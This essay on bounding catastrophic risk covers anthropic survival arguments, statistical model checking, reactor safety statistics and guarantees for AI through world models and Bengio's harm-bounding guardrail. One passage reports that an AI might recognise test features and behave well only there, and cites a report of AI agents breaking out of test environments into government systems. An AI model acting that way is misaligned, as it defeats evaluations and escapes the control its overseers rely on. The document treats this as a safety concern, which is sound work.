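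Physicists could reasonably reply that the risk would be far below 0.15% even if they had never written a safety report, because a disaster requires several speculative ideas to be true together. This reply could also be wrong, but it would have to be wrong in addition to the other arguments. The reply seems stronger for black holes and strangelets than Ord and colleagues allow, but it doesn't justify extremely small figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a number can describe the risk if the physics is right, but hardly anyone could be that sure of the physics.

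### Is survival evidence of safety?

Jaffe and colleagues also considered whether a collision could tip empty space into a state of lower energy. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees had estimated that cosmic rays had produced about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions close enough for the effects to have reached us. Since we are still here, the estimated risk from RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions is no more than 2 in 10³⁶, or 2 in 10²⁶ if only gold nuclei count.

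Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, object that nobody could have observed anything but survival. Even if such disasters sterilised a typical region of the universe every 10,000 years, the only observers would be in regions that had escaped, and their records would show no disaster, just as ours do. Ord and colleagues call this a demonstrated flaw in the safety case for RHIC. The objection is much stronger against the argument about empty space than against the strangelet bounds, because people on Earth can see other stars explode, and could have seen a ruined Moon unless its destruction had killed them too.

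Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that doesn't depend on our survival. For black holes and strange matter, they used the fact that the other planets in the solar system have not turned into either. For a change in empty space, which nobody could see coming, they used the date of the Earth's formation, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If disasters were frequent, few regions would last long enough for planets to form late, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth's late formation would be very unlikely if disasters happened more often than once every 1.1 billion years on average, and they rejected rates that high with 99.9% confidence. They then assumed that nature produces dangerous collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, which gave an upper bound on the risk from accelerators of 1 in 10¹² per year.

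In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent found a mistake in the original version of their argument. An asteroid or a strangelet can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed. A planet that forms late is as likely as one that forms early to last long enough for observers to evolve, so its formation date is not evidence of how frequent these disasters are. In the revised paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent and use the date only for the change in empty space, which could also destroy a region before its planets formed. Kent also rejected the factor of 1,000, because Jaffe and colleagues had established a factor of only 10 on sufficiently cautious assumptions, and nobody had shown that the chance of those assumptions being true was small compared with 1 in 10¹².

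Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) named the wider problem in *Anthropic shadow*, a paper on estimating extinction risk from the historical record. Suppose each period has a 10% chance of an asteroid impact, and 90% of impacts kill every observer. Only about 1% of the worlds that survive a period will have had an impact in it. If their inhabitants estimated the danger just by counting impacts, they would seem to underestimate it by a factor of about nine.

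Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that the historical record has this bias. Whether it does depends on whether survival itself counts as evidence. Suppose the inhabitants have had 100 periods without an impact and want to know whether the chance per period is 10% or 1%:

| What counts as evidence | How strongly the record favours 1% over 10% |
|---|---|
| The clean record and their survival | 14,000 to 1 |
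| Only the clean record, taking survival for granted | 2.7 to 1 |

An immortal observer in space who watched the same planet for 100 periods would get the same result as the first row. Survivors on worlds with frequent impacts have misleadingly clean records, but those worlds also have far fewer survivors, and the two effects cancel exactly.

There is a good case for treating survival as evidence of safety. Suppose a patient knows that her operation kills either 1% or 99% of patients and thinks the two equally likely. If she wakes up, she should be 99% confident that it was the safer kind, even though she could not have observed her own death. But she existed before the operation, whereas the early Earth had no observers. In a large enough universe, some planets will have observers however frequent the disasters are, and philosophers disagree about whether people on one of those planets can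 learn anything about the danger from the fact that they exist.

People who start a series of risky deployments are in the patient's position, since they exist before the series begins. Their chance of surviving 1,000 real deployments is 0.004% if the risk per deployment is 0.01, but 90% if it is 0.0001. Surviving all 1,000 would be strong evidence against the higher figure, but they would have had to take the risk 1,000 times to get it.

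## What simulated runs can show about a real deployment

Developers simulate deployments to get the evidence that many real ones would provide, without the danger. The developer in the 2,995-run example uses a simple form of statistical model checking. This method requires a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world, with a probability for each possible next step. A program draws random runs from the model and checks each one against a formal property, such as "the fuel casing stays below 1,200°C for the first hour". Each run either has the property or lacks it, so the program can count the failures and report limits on the probability of failure at a chosen confidence level.

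For a small model, a program can calculate this probability exactly by going through every possible state. But a model of 100 components, each either working or broken, has about 10³⁰ states. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) explains that random runs avoid this problem because they need hardly any memory, however large the model is. The number of runs needed depends on the precision and confidence the user wants, not on how complicated the model is.

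### How many runs a claim needs

Many programs choose the number of runs with an inequality that the statistician Okamoto proved in 1959 and Hoeffding later generalised. After n runs, the share of failures lies within ε of the true probability, except with a probability of at most δ, if

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Estimating p to within 0.001 at 95% confidence therefore takes about 1.84 million runs, more than 600 times as many as 2,995. The inequality requires so many because it holds for every p, including values near one half, where results vary most. It also limits errors in both directions and applies however many runs fail. The developer needs only an upper limit, and 2,995 runs give a limit of 0.001 only if none of them ends in catastrophe. With 2,995 runs and no catastrophe, the inequality would show only that p is below about 0.025.

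| Claim at 95% confidence | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Any p to within 0.01, by the inequality | 18,445 |
| Any p to within 0.01, by exact binomial probabilities | at most 9,701 |
| Any p to within 0.001, by the inequality | 1.84 million |
| p below 0.001, if no run fails | 2,995 |
| p below one in a billion, if no run fails | 3 billion |

If 1,000 computers each completed one run per second, they could finish 3 billion runs in five weeks. A developer with a fast simulator could therefore report a risk below one in a billion, which no realistic number of real deployments could support.

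### Intervals that are wrong too often

Budde and colleagues call a method sound if its coverage is at least the stated confidence level for every possible p. Many common methods reach that level only on average over all values of p and fall below it for some values.

The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 estimated standard errors on either side of the observed failure frequency. If no run fails, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval contains only zero. A system with a failure risk of 0.0001 per run will complete 2,995 runs without a failure 74% of the time, so the interval would miss the true risk at least 74% of the time.

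Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of the current tools. When the user fixes the number of runs in advance, five of the eight tools that allow this use a sound method. When the tool itself sets the number of runs, only two of ten do. Most of the others keep sampling until the interval is narrow enough, which makes them likely to stop when chance early results have produced a narrow interval that misses the true probability. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities. Its usual two-sided form gives an upper limit of 0.0012 after 2,995 clean runs, because half of the 5% error allowance is assigned to the lower limit. The developer gets 0.001 by using the full 5% for the upper limit.

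Clean runs are even less informative about expected harm. In one of Budde and colleagues' examples, most runs score 0, but a rare outcome is so large that the true average is 1. When they drew 500 runs at a time, the textbook 95% interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time, because an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is absent from 61% of such samples. No method can guarantee 95% coverage here without a limit on how large the harm could be. If that limit is 8 billion deaths, 2,995 clean runs are compatible with an expected 8 million deaths per deployment.

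### Fifty-nine runs for a reactor

Nuclear engineers use the same arithmetic to support a much weaker claim. If a large pipe broke and a reactor lost its coolant, the metal casing around the fuel might overheat. The NRC requires a "high probability" that the casing would stay within limits, including a maximum temperature of 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Shockling's *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, a 2015 paper from the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, explains that in American practice "high probability" means 95% probability with 95% confidence, or "95/95".

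Engineers draw the details of the accident at random, such as the type of break and the state of the plant, and run a computer code that predicts the temperature. They do this 59 times and report the highest result. If each run has a 95% chance of staying below the code's 95th percentile, the chance that all 59 do is

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.0485$$

The highest of the 59 temperatures is therefore at or above the 95th percentile with just over 95% confidence. If it is below 2,200°F, the engineers can claim that at most 5% of such accidents would exceed the limit. That 5% applies only after a pipe has broken, which is unlikely. According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), the German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced this formula, named after the statistician Wilks, to nuclear engineering in the early 1990s.

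Pál and Makai, in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, object that a second analysis can easily give a higher limit, and a second set of 59 runs does have an even chance of producing a higher maximum than the first. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) concludes that the method is neither repeatable nor objective, and recommends a variant of the Clopper–Pearson method. This is a fair objection to the reported temperature, but the 95% confidence level is still correct despite the variation between samples. If an analyst repeated the analysis without disclosing it and reported the lower maximum, the confidence would drop to about 90%.

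Shockling tested the method on 2,725 code predictions, treating them as the real accidents. The 95th percentile of the predicted temperatures was 1,771°F. In 10,000 simulated analyses of 59 runs each, the highest temperature averaged 1,921°F and fell below 1,771°F in about 5% of the analyses, as the theory predicts. Engineers can instead make 181 runs and report the fifth-highest temperature, which averaged 1,839°F. The extra runs therefore removed more than half of the overestimate.

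In practice, the runs come from the code and the accident would happen in a reactor. Shockling therefore added random errors to the predictions, which made the highest temperatures higher still and so raised the confidence. A code that consistently predicts temperatures too low has the opposite effect. Shockling's averages fit a bell curve closely, and this makes it possible to calculate roughly what an 80°F error in that direction would do:

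| Error in the code | Confidence with 59 runs | Confidence with 181 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| Random, typically 80°F either way | 97% | 98% |
| Always 80°F too low | about 75% | about 40% |

In the last row, the larger sample makes the claim *less* reliable. More runs bring the reported temperature closer to the code's own 95th percentile, which is 80°F below the real one. The overestimate from the smaller sample had partly offset that error.

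Shockling writes that the 95/95 claim would apply directly to the real system only if the code were a perfect model, and that it never is. Engineers deliberately make the code predict higher temperatures than they expect, and somebody has to judge whether the predictions are high enough. For reactors, people can base that judgement on experiments with pipes, pumps and heated fuel rods.

### Guaranteed safe AI

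Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI to provide guarantees based on three components. The world model describes what the AI's actions would do, the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier checks how reliably the AI meets the specification within the world model. They argue that ordinary tests are not enough, because failing to find a fault doesn't show there isn't one. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

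Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 5 are kinds of testing, including automated searches for inputs that make the AI fail. At level 6, the verifier would cover every possible input if it ran forever. At level 8, a formula shows how much remains uncovered after a finite time. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to check. They think that strong guarantees need at least level 8.

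The bound from 2,995 random runs fits best at level 8, although a verifier at that level would also search the AI's internal workings for weaknesses. It doesn't reach level 9, where the true probability must be no higher than the verifier's figure, because a 95% bound can be too low in up to 5% of uses. Budde and colleagues would still call the method sound, since it is wrong no more often than its stated error rate. A regulator who reads "sound upper bound" should therefore ask whether the bound can be wrong. Even a proof that the probability of failure is zero applies only to the world model.

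World models have their own ranking, from 0 to 5, which doesn't depend on the number of runs. A simulator that is learned from data and can't be inspected is at level 1. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the whole model, and level 4 requires a proof that it agrees with the laws of physics.

People are especially hard to model, and often nobody knows how likely they are to behave in a given way. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the AI to be safe under each of them. Suppose a developer lists 1,000 patterns of behaviour and gets 2,995 clean runs with each. These runs give 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.001 under all 1,000 patterns, because if the risk were higher under any pattern, at least one of that pattern's runs would probably have failed. The runs give no information about patterns missing from the list.

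ARIA, a publicly funded British research agency, supports this kind of work through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. According to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he told *The Guardian* in January 2026 that economic pressure made it unlikely that researchers would learn in time how to establish that advanced AI systems are reliable. He said the next best thing was to control and limit the harm.

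The programme has continued in a revised form. Ammann, its programme director, writes in the second version of its thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the thinking behind it has evolved since early 2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists Dalrymple as technical adviser and describes a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains. A supply chain is a sensible place to start because its world model can be limited to a small part of the world. ARIA still accepts proposals, reviews them every quarter and expects to fund a small number.

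### A bound for each action

Another approach is to assess the AI's actions one at a time while it is running. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, calls tests before release "spot checks", because they use special cases to judge the whole system. He proposes a guardrail that estimates an upper bound on the probability of harm from each proposed action and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

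*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the method to a committee of wise people who each have a theory of how the world works. One of them is right, but nobody knows who. If the guardrail averages their predictions, the majority can outweigh the member who correctly foresees a disaster. If it always follows the most worried member, it will never underestimate the danger, but it may block almost everything. The proposed guardrail therefore follows the most worried member whose theory is still plausible.

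To decide what is plausible, the guardrail updates its credence in each theory as data arrive and ranks the theories from most to least credible. It keeps a theory if that theory holds at least a share α of the total credence in itself and the theories above it. Suppose four theories remain, and they disagree about an action:

| Theory | Credence | Share of the credence down to this rank | Probability of harm |
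|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100% | 0.0001 |
| B | 20% | 22% | 0.0005 |
| C | 8% | 8% | 0.02 |
| D | 2% | 2% | 0.5 |

The average probability of harm, weighted by credence, is about 0.012. If α is 5%, the guardrail drops theory D and reports a bound of 0.02. If α is 1%, it keeps D and reports 0.5.

For 95% confidence, the theorem requires α to be less than 5% of the credence that the true theory had before any data arrived. If that credence was 10%, α must be below 0.5%, so the guardrail has to keep theory D.

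The proof works because data seldom count heavily against the true theory. If the true theory starts with a credence of 10%, the probability that its credence *ever* falls below 0.5% is at most 5%, however long the guardrail runs. Unless that happens, the true theory stays among the plausible ones, so the highest probability of harm among them is at least as high as the true probability. The 95% therefore describes how often the bound holds across all the data the guardrail might receive, even though the guardrail itself works with credences. It covers all actions together, which is an advantage when one mistake could be final.

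The limit on harm still applies to each action separately, so a guardrail that allows a 10% probability of harm per action could allow a 93% probability over 25 actions.

Bengio and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary slot machine with ten levers, which explodes if it pays out too much. With a very small α, the guardrail blocked nearly every lever, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a large α, it blocked very little and explosions were common. The bound was then usually too low for levers with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, even though it was high enough most of the time overall.

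### What if no theory is right?

The theorem assumes that the true theory is on the list with a credence above zero. The list can be infinite, as long as one can number the theories 1, 2, 3 and so on. Nobody knows the true theory's starting credence, so anyone who sets α also has to assume a minimum for it.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the theorem, argues that the first assumption requires the kind of assurance the guarantee was supposed to provide. To know that the list includes the true theory, a developer would have to establish that the AI's world model is adequate for everything relevant to harm. If the true theory is missing, the theorem does not guarantee that the bound is even approximately correct.

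This is right about the theorem, but the charge of circularity is a little too strong. A developer can have good reason to think a list includes the true theory without knowing which one it is. A broad enough list might include every theory a computer could express. However, nobody could do the exact calculations with such a list, and any practical version would leave theories out or approximate their credences. Bengio expects more computing power to bring the approximations closer to the exact answer, but it would do so only for the theories on the list.

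Data can also fail to separate two theories that are on the list. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm happens with one that predicts when the sensors record harm. While the sensors work, both theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data favours either. Their predictions differ for an action that disables the sensors, and the guardrail must still treat both theories as plausible when the AI proposes such an action.

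### The risk that more runs leave in place

In statistical model checking, the confidence level covers only the error from drawing a limited number of runs. The calculation treats the world model as correct. Suppose the developer has a 1% doubt that the simulator contains the mechanism that would cause a catastrophe, and thinks the real risk would be 10% if it doesn't. By the formula for a possibly flawed argument, this adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the risk of the real deployment:

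| Clean runs | 95% bound within the model | Real risk if the risk within the model equals the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 3 million | 0.000001 | 0.001001 |
| 3 billion | 0.000000001 | 0.001000001 |

The first thousandfold increase in runs halves the total, and the second reduces it by only 0.1%. No further increase can bring it below 0.001.

A clean record may even be a reason to doubt the simulator more. Suppose the developer had expected a complete simulator to produce at least one catastrophe with a probability of one half. A simulator without the fatal mechanism would produce a clean record for certain. After the clean record, the probability that the mechanism is missing rises from 1% to

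$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.5} \approx 0.02$$

so the amount added to the risk doubles to 0.002. An engineer who expected trouble and saw none should check the simulator before celebrating.

If the simulator has a 1% chance of missing a mechanism that would raise the real risk of catastrophe to 10%, that possibility adds 0.001 to the total risk. Real trials could settle whether the risk is as high as 10%, but only by taking that risk repeatedly. A safeguard that doesn't depend on the simulator would be more useful. If containment cut the 10% risk to 1%, the total risk would fall by 0.0009, a reduction that billions of extra simulated runs could not achieve.

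An AI under test can also be a source of error. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an AI might recognise features that occur only in tests and behave well when it sees them. If it always recognised the simulator, even a million runs would show only how it behaves in simulators. Developers also cannot assume that a test will stay separate from the world. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reports that AI agents have broken out of test environments and accessed government systems.

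### The case for explicit assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every method of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. A world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so other people can examine and correct them. This is a good reason to prefer a guarantee with a published world model to a developer's general impression that a system is safe. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb might have done better if they had written down their assumption that lithium-7 would contribute nothing, because physicists could then have tested it. Writing down assumptions helps less with an error like Kelvin's about the age of the Earth, which nobody could have corrected at the time.

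They also argue that an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans only in a world predictable enough to model. This is plausible for disasters that require such planning, but the AI's own model of the world might be one that no human can read. An AI could also cause a disaster by accident, without predicting it.

Dalrymple and colleagues would include doubt about the world model in the guarantee. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and the AI is safe within the model for n steps, the probability that it is safe in reality is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With an error probability of one in a million per step, a deployment of 1,000 steps could have a risk of about 0.001. Because most steps are harmless, developers can check the model by comparing its predictions with what happens in millions of them. About 3 million correct predictions in a row would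 support an error rate below one in a million, but this assumes that the steps that lead to a catastrophe are as predictable as ordinary ones, and they may well not be.

Some engineers already correct their models while a system is running. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) describes this for underwater vehicles that can turn valves without a human operator. The researchers check a model of the vehicle before the mission and update the model's probabilities during the mission, so that the vehicle can change its plan or abort if it no longer meets a safety requirement.

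The method uses a range of prior probabilities, and surprising data make the range wider. Suppose engineers expect a vehicle to drift out of position on 10% to 20% of attempts, and give this expectation the weight of 10 to 100 earlier attempts. If the vehicle drifts on 15 of the next 100 attempts, the range narrows to 12.5–17.5%. If it drifts on 50 instead, the range moves to 30–47%, which is wider than at the start and a sign that something in the model is wrong.

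The update changes the probabilities of events that the engineers have put in the model, but can't add an event they never thought of. Zhao and colleagues also treat catastrophic failures separately, because they expect to have no examples to learn from. For those failures, a monitor has to rely on earlier signs of trouble, such as the drifting, and can prevent a catastrophe only if the signs appear while there is still time to abort.

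## Whether 95% confidence in a bound justifies going ahead

Monitoring can limit the damage once a system is running, but the decision to run it comes first and depends on the probability that this one deployment ends in catastrophe. Being 95% confident that p is below 0.001 puts only an upper limit on that probability. Bishop and colleagues derived this limit for software in safety systems.

Suppose an expert has credence 1 − x that p is at most y, and tells us nothing else. To find the highest predictive probability she could have, we push her credence as far towards danger as her statement allows. The share 1 − x can lie no higher than y. The remaining share x can lie at 1, where catastrophe is certain. The average is then

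$$(1-x)\times y + x\times 1 = x + y - xy$$

For 95% confidence in a bound of 0.001, this is about 5.1%, roughly 150 times the 0.00033 that a uniform prior gives after 2,995 clean runs. Ord and colleagues' formula for a possibly flawed argument also gives 5.1% if the argument has a 5% chance of being flawed and a flaw would make catastrophe certain.

The derivation requires a credence that the system meets the limit, but the developer's 95% is the coverage of the method that produced the bound. The two are almost equal under a uniform prior, but in the batch of 900 riskier and 100 safer systems, a clean record justified only 62% credence that the system met the limit. So anyone who puts 5% into the formula has chosen a prior, or at least assumed that some reasonable prior would give that figure.

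### Where the other 5% can be

The 5.1% ceiling is so high because the bare claim leaves out where the 95% came from. If it came from clean runs, hardly any of the remaining 5% credence can be on a failure probability of 1, since a system that always fails would have failed on the first run. Even to keep 5% credence on p = 0.01 after 2,995 clean runs, someone would have had to start out believing that value was at least 30 billion times as likely as any value within the limit.

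That reasoning assumes that the runs are evidence about the real system. If an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that the simulator is wrong, and clean runs can't reduce that doubt, then 5.1% is the correct ceiling for her. To get below it, she has to argue that the real system would probably be safe even if the simulator were wrong.

Some engineers want to use 0.001 as a plain risk figure in a larger calculation, without arguing about what lies above it. They can do so if they are confident enough in a stricter limit. Setting x + y − xy equal to 0.001 gives the confidence they need:

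| Stricter limit on p | Confidence needed to claim 0.001 | Clean runs that would give this confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0009 | 99.99% | 10,200 |
| 0.0005 | 99.95% | 15,200 |
| 0.0001 | 99.91% | 70,100 |

The required confidence is at least 99.9% however strict the limit, because the remaining doubt alone must not exceed 0.001. The combination of limit and confidence that needs the fewest clean runs takes about 10,200, more than three times the developer's 2,995. With a uniform prior, the predictive probability of failure would fall to 0.001 after only 998 clean runs.

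### How confident was anyone in Sizewell B?

The public argument over Sizewell B's protection software went on for years. In Hansard (1990), the official record of the British Parliament, a minister promised that the nuclear inspectorate would not permit fuel loading, then due in December 1993, until it had approved the safety case for the whole protection system. The inspectorate published its requirements for the software, and Hansard's *Sizewell B* repeats that the inspectorate would not consent to the software's operation without an acceptable case. In Hansard (1992), a minister called validation "well advanced" and mentioned meetings with American, Canadian and French regulators. By the following month, MPs had forwarded six letters from worried constituents and officials had answered about 300 pre-printed postcards (Hansard, 1993).

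Bishop and colleagues recall that at one stage the reasoning for accepting one failure in 1,000 demands, instead of the original one in 10,000, seemed to be roughly this: we are reasonably confident in one in 10,000, so claiming only one in 1,000 is cautious enough for us to treat that figure as true. By their formula, this works only for someone 99.91% confident in one in 10,000, the figure in dispute.

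They found no clear account of how confident the assessor was in either figure, how confident the regulator needed to be, or what anyone did about the remaining doubt. Suppose the regulator was 99% confident that the probability of failure was at most one in 1,000. Without further information, the overall probability of failure could be as high as 1.1%, eleven times the accepted figure.

The plant had a hardware backup as well as the software. According to *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, the two protection systems together had to fail on no more than one demand in 10 million. This figure typically came from multiplying one in 1,000 for the software by one in 10,000 for the hardware. With 1.1% for the software, the product would be about one in 900,000, which is much worse than the target, though perhaps not alarming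 for a reactor that seldom needs its protection system. The tests that followed licensing make the decision look sound, but their results weren't available when it was made.

After the licensing, a British advisory committee on nuclear safety set up a study group on safety-critical computers, chaired by one of Bishop's co-authors. British operators already had to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Members of the group suggested that operators should also have to be "as confident as reasonably practicable" that they had achieved the claimed level of safety. Nobody had adopted the proposal by 2011, although the inspectorate's 2006 principles do require an independent team to check the finished software.

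The worst-case formula gives a good reason to take the proposal seriously. Doubt and risk enter it in the same way, and the doubt is usually much larger. If a developer is 95% confident in a limit of 0.001, halving the limit to 0.0005 at the same confidence lowers the ceiling only from 5.10% to 5.05%, while halving the doubt, so that the developer is 97.5% confident in 0.001, lowers it to 2.6%. A developer who has to choose between making a safe system safer and checking that it is safe should therefore often choose to check.

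### When two protection systems can fail together

Multiplying one in 1,000 by one in 10,000 is valid only if the two systems don't tend to fail on the same demands. ONR considers this an open question for two complex computer systems, so it normally expects one of them to be simple hardware. A 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson supports this caution. They compared programs written independently to the same specification. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reports that each program was extremely reliable, but that several failed on the same test substantially more often than expected.

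Bev Littlewood, another of Bishop's co-authors, and John Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent in this sense. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a complex main channel and a backup so simple that it might have no faults. The assessor estimates the probability that the main channel fails on a demand, and assigns a credence to the backup having any fault. She pessimistically assumes that a faulty backup always fails when needed. Whether the backup is fault-free doesn't depend on which demand comes up, so she can multiply the two numbers unless some common cause, such as a misunderstood requirement, makes both channels fail.

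Suppose the main channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and the backup has a one-in-1,000 chance of being faulty. The assessor allows one in 100,000 for common causes, since by British convention nobody may claim less. The probability of failure is then

$$10^{-5} + (1-10^{-5})\times 10^{-3}\times 10^{-3} \approx 1.1\times 10^{-5}$$

This has the same form as the worst-case formula, with the allowance for common causes replacing the doubt. That allowance makes up about nine-tenths of the total, and it is a judgement that no amount of testing on either channel will improve.

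### Worst-case beliefs after a clean record

The ceiling falls quickly if the expert's confidence came from another source, such as a design review, and the tests are extra evidence. Bishop and colleagues looked for the prior that fits her stated confidence and gives the highest predictive probability after a clean record, an approach now called conservative Bayesian inference. The worst prior still has only two points. It puts probability 1 − x at the limit and x at a higher value, which is high enough to matter but not so high that the tests would probably have exposed it.

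Their results for a limit of 0.0005 show how fast the pessimism fades:

| Demands without a failure | Worst case if the expert began 95% confident | Worst case if she began 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0505 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.0133 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.0023 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.00088 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.00052 | 0.00050 |

A single success cuts the worst-case probability of catastrophe by about three-quarters, because it rules out a system that always fails. In the 2,995-run example, an engineer who was 95% confident in the 0.001 bound before the simulations could conclude afterwards that the probability of catastrophe was at most 0.001006. She needs a source for that 95% other than the runs themselves, because otherwise she would be counting the same evidence twice.

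However long the system runs without failing, the worst case can't fall below the limit, because the worst prior gives no credence to any lower probability of failure. Bishop and colleagues thought most experts would find this too pessimistic. The worst case can fall further if the expert thinks the system might be free of faults. Someone who gives that possibility a credence of one half, and who began 99% confident that the probability of failure per demand was at most 0.0005, can claim 0.00019 after 1,000 demands without a failure. Bishop and colleagues expected experts to be more comfortable judging whether a very simple program is perfect than claiming that a complex one must have faults but will almost never fail.

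The prior that is most pessimistic about one question may not be the most pessimistic about another. Suppose we know only that an expert is 95% confident that each run's risk is at most 0.001. In the worst case, she puts the risk of the next run at 5.1%. But her confidence in the bound also means she must give at least a 35% chance to surviving 1,000 runs. Applying the 5.1% figure to each run would wrongly put that chance at practically zero.

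In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) solved a much more general version of the problem. An assessor can divide her credence among any number of ranges for p, observe both successes and failures, and calculate the lowest probability of getting through any number of future demands. They stress that this conservatism is "relative, not absolute", and that the worst-case prior doesn't describe what the assessor believes. A developer who advertises a "conservative" figure should therefore be able to say which question it is conservative for.

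### When more successes lower confidence

All these calculations treat the tests as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, asked what happens if the assessor slightly doubts this. Their model adds an unknown, the probability that a test fails if the previous one failed. The tests are independent if this probability equals p, and failures cluster if it is higher. In the extreme case, every test has the same result as the first, so a system with a risk just above one in 10,000 could be almost 99.99% likely to pass any number of tests.

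They considered assessors with 5% credence that failures cluster. As clean tests accumulated, the assessors' worst-case confidence in a limit of one in 10,000 first rose, then peaked, then fell towards zero. (A suspicion that failures tend to be spread out made no visible difference.)

A simplified example shows why. Suppose an engineer has 75% credence that the risk is 0.0001 and 20% that it is 0.01, with independent runs in both cases. She gives the remaining 5% to a risk just above 0.001 in a faulty simulator that makes every run end the same way. Her credence that p is below 0.001 then changes as follows:

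| Clean runs | Credence that p is below 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 100 | 86% |
| 600 | 93% |
| 2,995 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 85% |
| 30,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 | 0.07% |

The first few hundred runs without a failure all but rule out a risk of 0.01. After that, a longer spotless record becomes suspicious. Even a system with a risk of 0.0001 should fail about ten times in 100,000 runs, so a test that the system can't fail would explain 100,000 runs without a failure much better. Salako and Zhao mention two ordinary ways this could happen: the test cases might be unusually easy, or the checking procedure might miss failures.

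If the engineer had put her 75% on a risk of exactly zero, her credence would not collapse, because a perfect system also produces a spotless record. It would level off at about 94%, and more runs could never help her distinguish a perfect system from a faulty simulator. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), the possibility of perfection prevents the collapse for simple reactor protection systems but not for driverless cars, whose software nobody expects to be perfect. For the cars, a few isolated failures can eventually leave the assessor more confident than no failures would, because they show that the outcomes vary. Nobody can collect final catastrophes for this purpose, but a developer can check whether a simulator produces smaller accidents at about the expected rate.

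Daniels and Tudor think statistical claims about software are mostly a mistake. They describe a program with a counter that overflows on the 65,536th use. After 65,535 successes, the usual calculation would give 95% confidence that the risk of failure per use is below 0.00005, even though the next use is certain to fail. A program that mishandles 29 February could run for 35,040 hours from March 2016 without trouble and fail the following day. They prefer the approach of the aviation standard DO-178C, which requires a disciplined development process and doesn't turn the result into a failure rate.

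Salako and Zhao's model wouldn't account for the overflow either, because it assumes a constant failure probability. Inspecting the code would easily reveal it, so Daniels and Tudor are right that testing should not be the only evidence. But an airline that buys software developed to DO-178C still judges that the risk is small enough to fly, whether or not anyone writes the figure down.

### Which number regulators compare with the limit

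An assessor with a probability distribution over p can report its 95th percentile, the value she is 95% sure p lies below, or its mean. American nuclear regulators ask for the mean when they judge the risk of a whole plant. An NRC staff paper (1997) gives guidelines of one in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and one in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactivity, and compares both with mean estimates. *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, the NRC's guide for owners who want to change a licensed plant, specifies the mean change in both frequencies.

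One advantage of means over percentile bounds is that analysts can add them. Suppose an analyst has 97% credence that fire can't damage a core, and 3% credence that it does so with a frequency of 0.1 per year. She has the same credences about floods and treats the two hazards as independent. Her 95% bound is zero for each hazard. But there is a 5.9% chance that at least one of them is dangerous, so her 95% bound on the total frequency is 0.1 per year. Her mean frequencies are 0.003 per year for each hazard and 0.006 for the two together, so the means reflect the risk even when she assesses each hazard alone.

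The mean also has a weakness, because it depends heavily on the unlikely values that analysts know least about. If the analyst reduced her 3% to 1%, perhaps on little more than a hunch, the mean would fall by two-thirds. The NRC wants its staff to consider how such uncertainties affect the comparison with a guideline. It also won't accept the calculated risk as the only basis for judging whether a plant has enough layers of defence, because of "unknown and unforeseen failure mechanisms". An owner therefore can't remove a barrier just because the model shows the plant would be safe without it.

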